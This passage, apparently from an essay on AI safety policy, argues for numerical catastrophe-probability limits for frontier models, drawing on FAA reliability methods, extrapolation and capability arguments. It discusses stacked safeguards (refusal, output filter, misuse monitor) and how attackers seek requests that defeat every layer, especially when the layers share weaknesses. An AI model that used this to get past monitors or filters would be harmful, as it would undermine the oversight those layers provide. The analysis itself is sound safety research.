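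Capability thresholds at least set a cautious burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI could reach that conclusion without estimating how often the model would cause a disaster. But the threshold does not specify how low the probability of disaster must be once safeguards are in place.

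### Whether anyone can show such low probabilities

One reason to leave out a number is that testing may be unable to verify it. Showing directly that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion flight hours without that failure, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flying day and night. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, but it also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient.

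Aviation instead splits the problem into parts that engineers can measure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the main system fails after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of having failed and the main system has a one in a million chance of failing per hour, the combined probability is one in a billion per hour. Engineers could support the two figures with about 3,000 checks of the backup and 3 million hours of running the main system, all without a failure. The FAA also expects them to look for common causes that could disable both, and to follow a stricter development process when a failure would be worse.

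An AI company could try the same method with three layers of protection: a model that refuses, a filter that checks its answers and a monitor that detects misuse. If each layer independently misses one dangerous request in 1,000, all three miss one in a billion. The method is promising for accidental failures but much weaker against attackers, who look for requests that defeat every layer. The layers may also share weaknesses if similar models power them. If 1% of the requests that get past the model also get past the other two layers, the combined miss rate is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than if the layers failed independently.

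Extrapolation can also estimate the risk of failures too rare to find by direct testing. The largest forecasts that Jones and colleagues tried covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. At that scale, a test of a million queries would extend the forecast to failures as rare as one in a billion. But they note that even data from a trial release can't account for changes in queries over time.

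A third approach is to argue that the model cannot cause the catastrophe, so its failure rate need not be tiny. Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on such limits on capability. These arguments become harder to make as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

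Any argument of this kind is only as reliable as the people making it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a catastrophic failure is impossible, and that if they are wrong, it happens on average once in ten million uses. A million tests without a failure would lower their doubt only from 10% to 9.1%, because a faulty system would pass them all 90% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe in the next ten million uses would still be 5.8%. To get that chance below 1%, the engineers would have to be more than 98% sure before testing began.

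The objection is therefore correct about testing alone, but numerical limits are still useful because they require a company to state which assumptions its argument depends on and how sure it is of them. If the company can't defend those assumptions, it can allow fewer uses. The EU chapter's examples of safeguards include giving access to vetted users first and expanding it gradually. With 100,000 uses instead of 10 million, a 1% limit on the chance of catastrophe permits a failure rate of one in 10 million instead of one in a billion. Showing that rate by testing alone would still take the 30 million clean tests calculated earlier.
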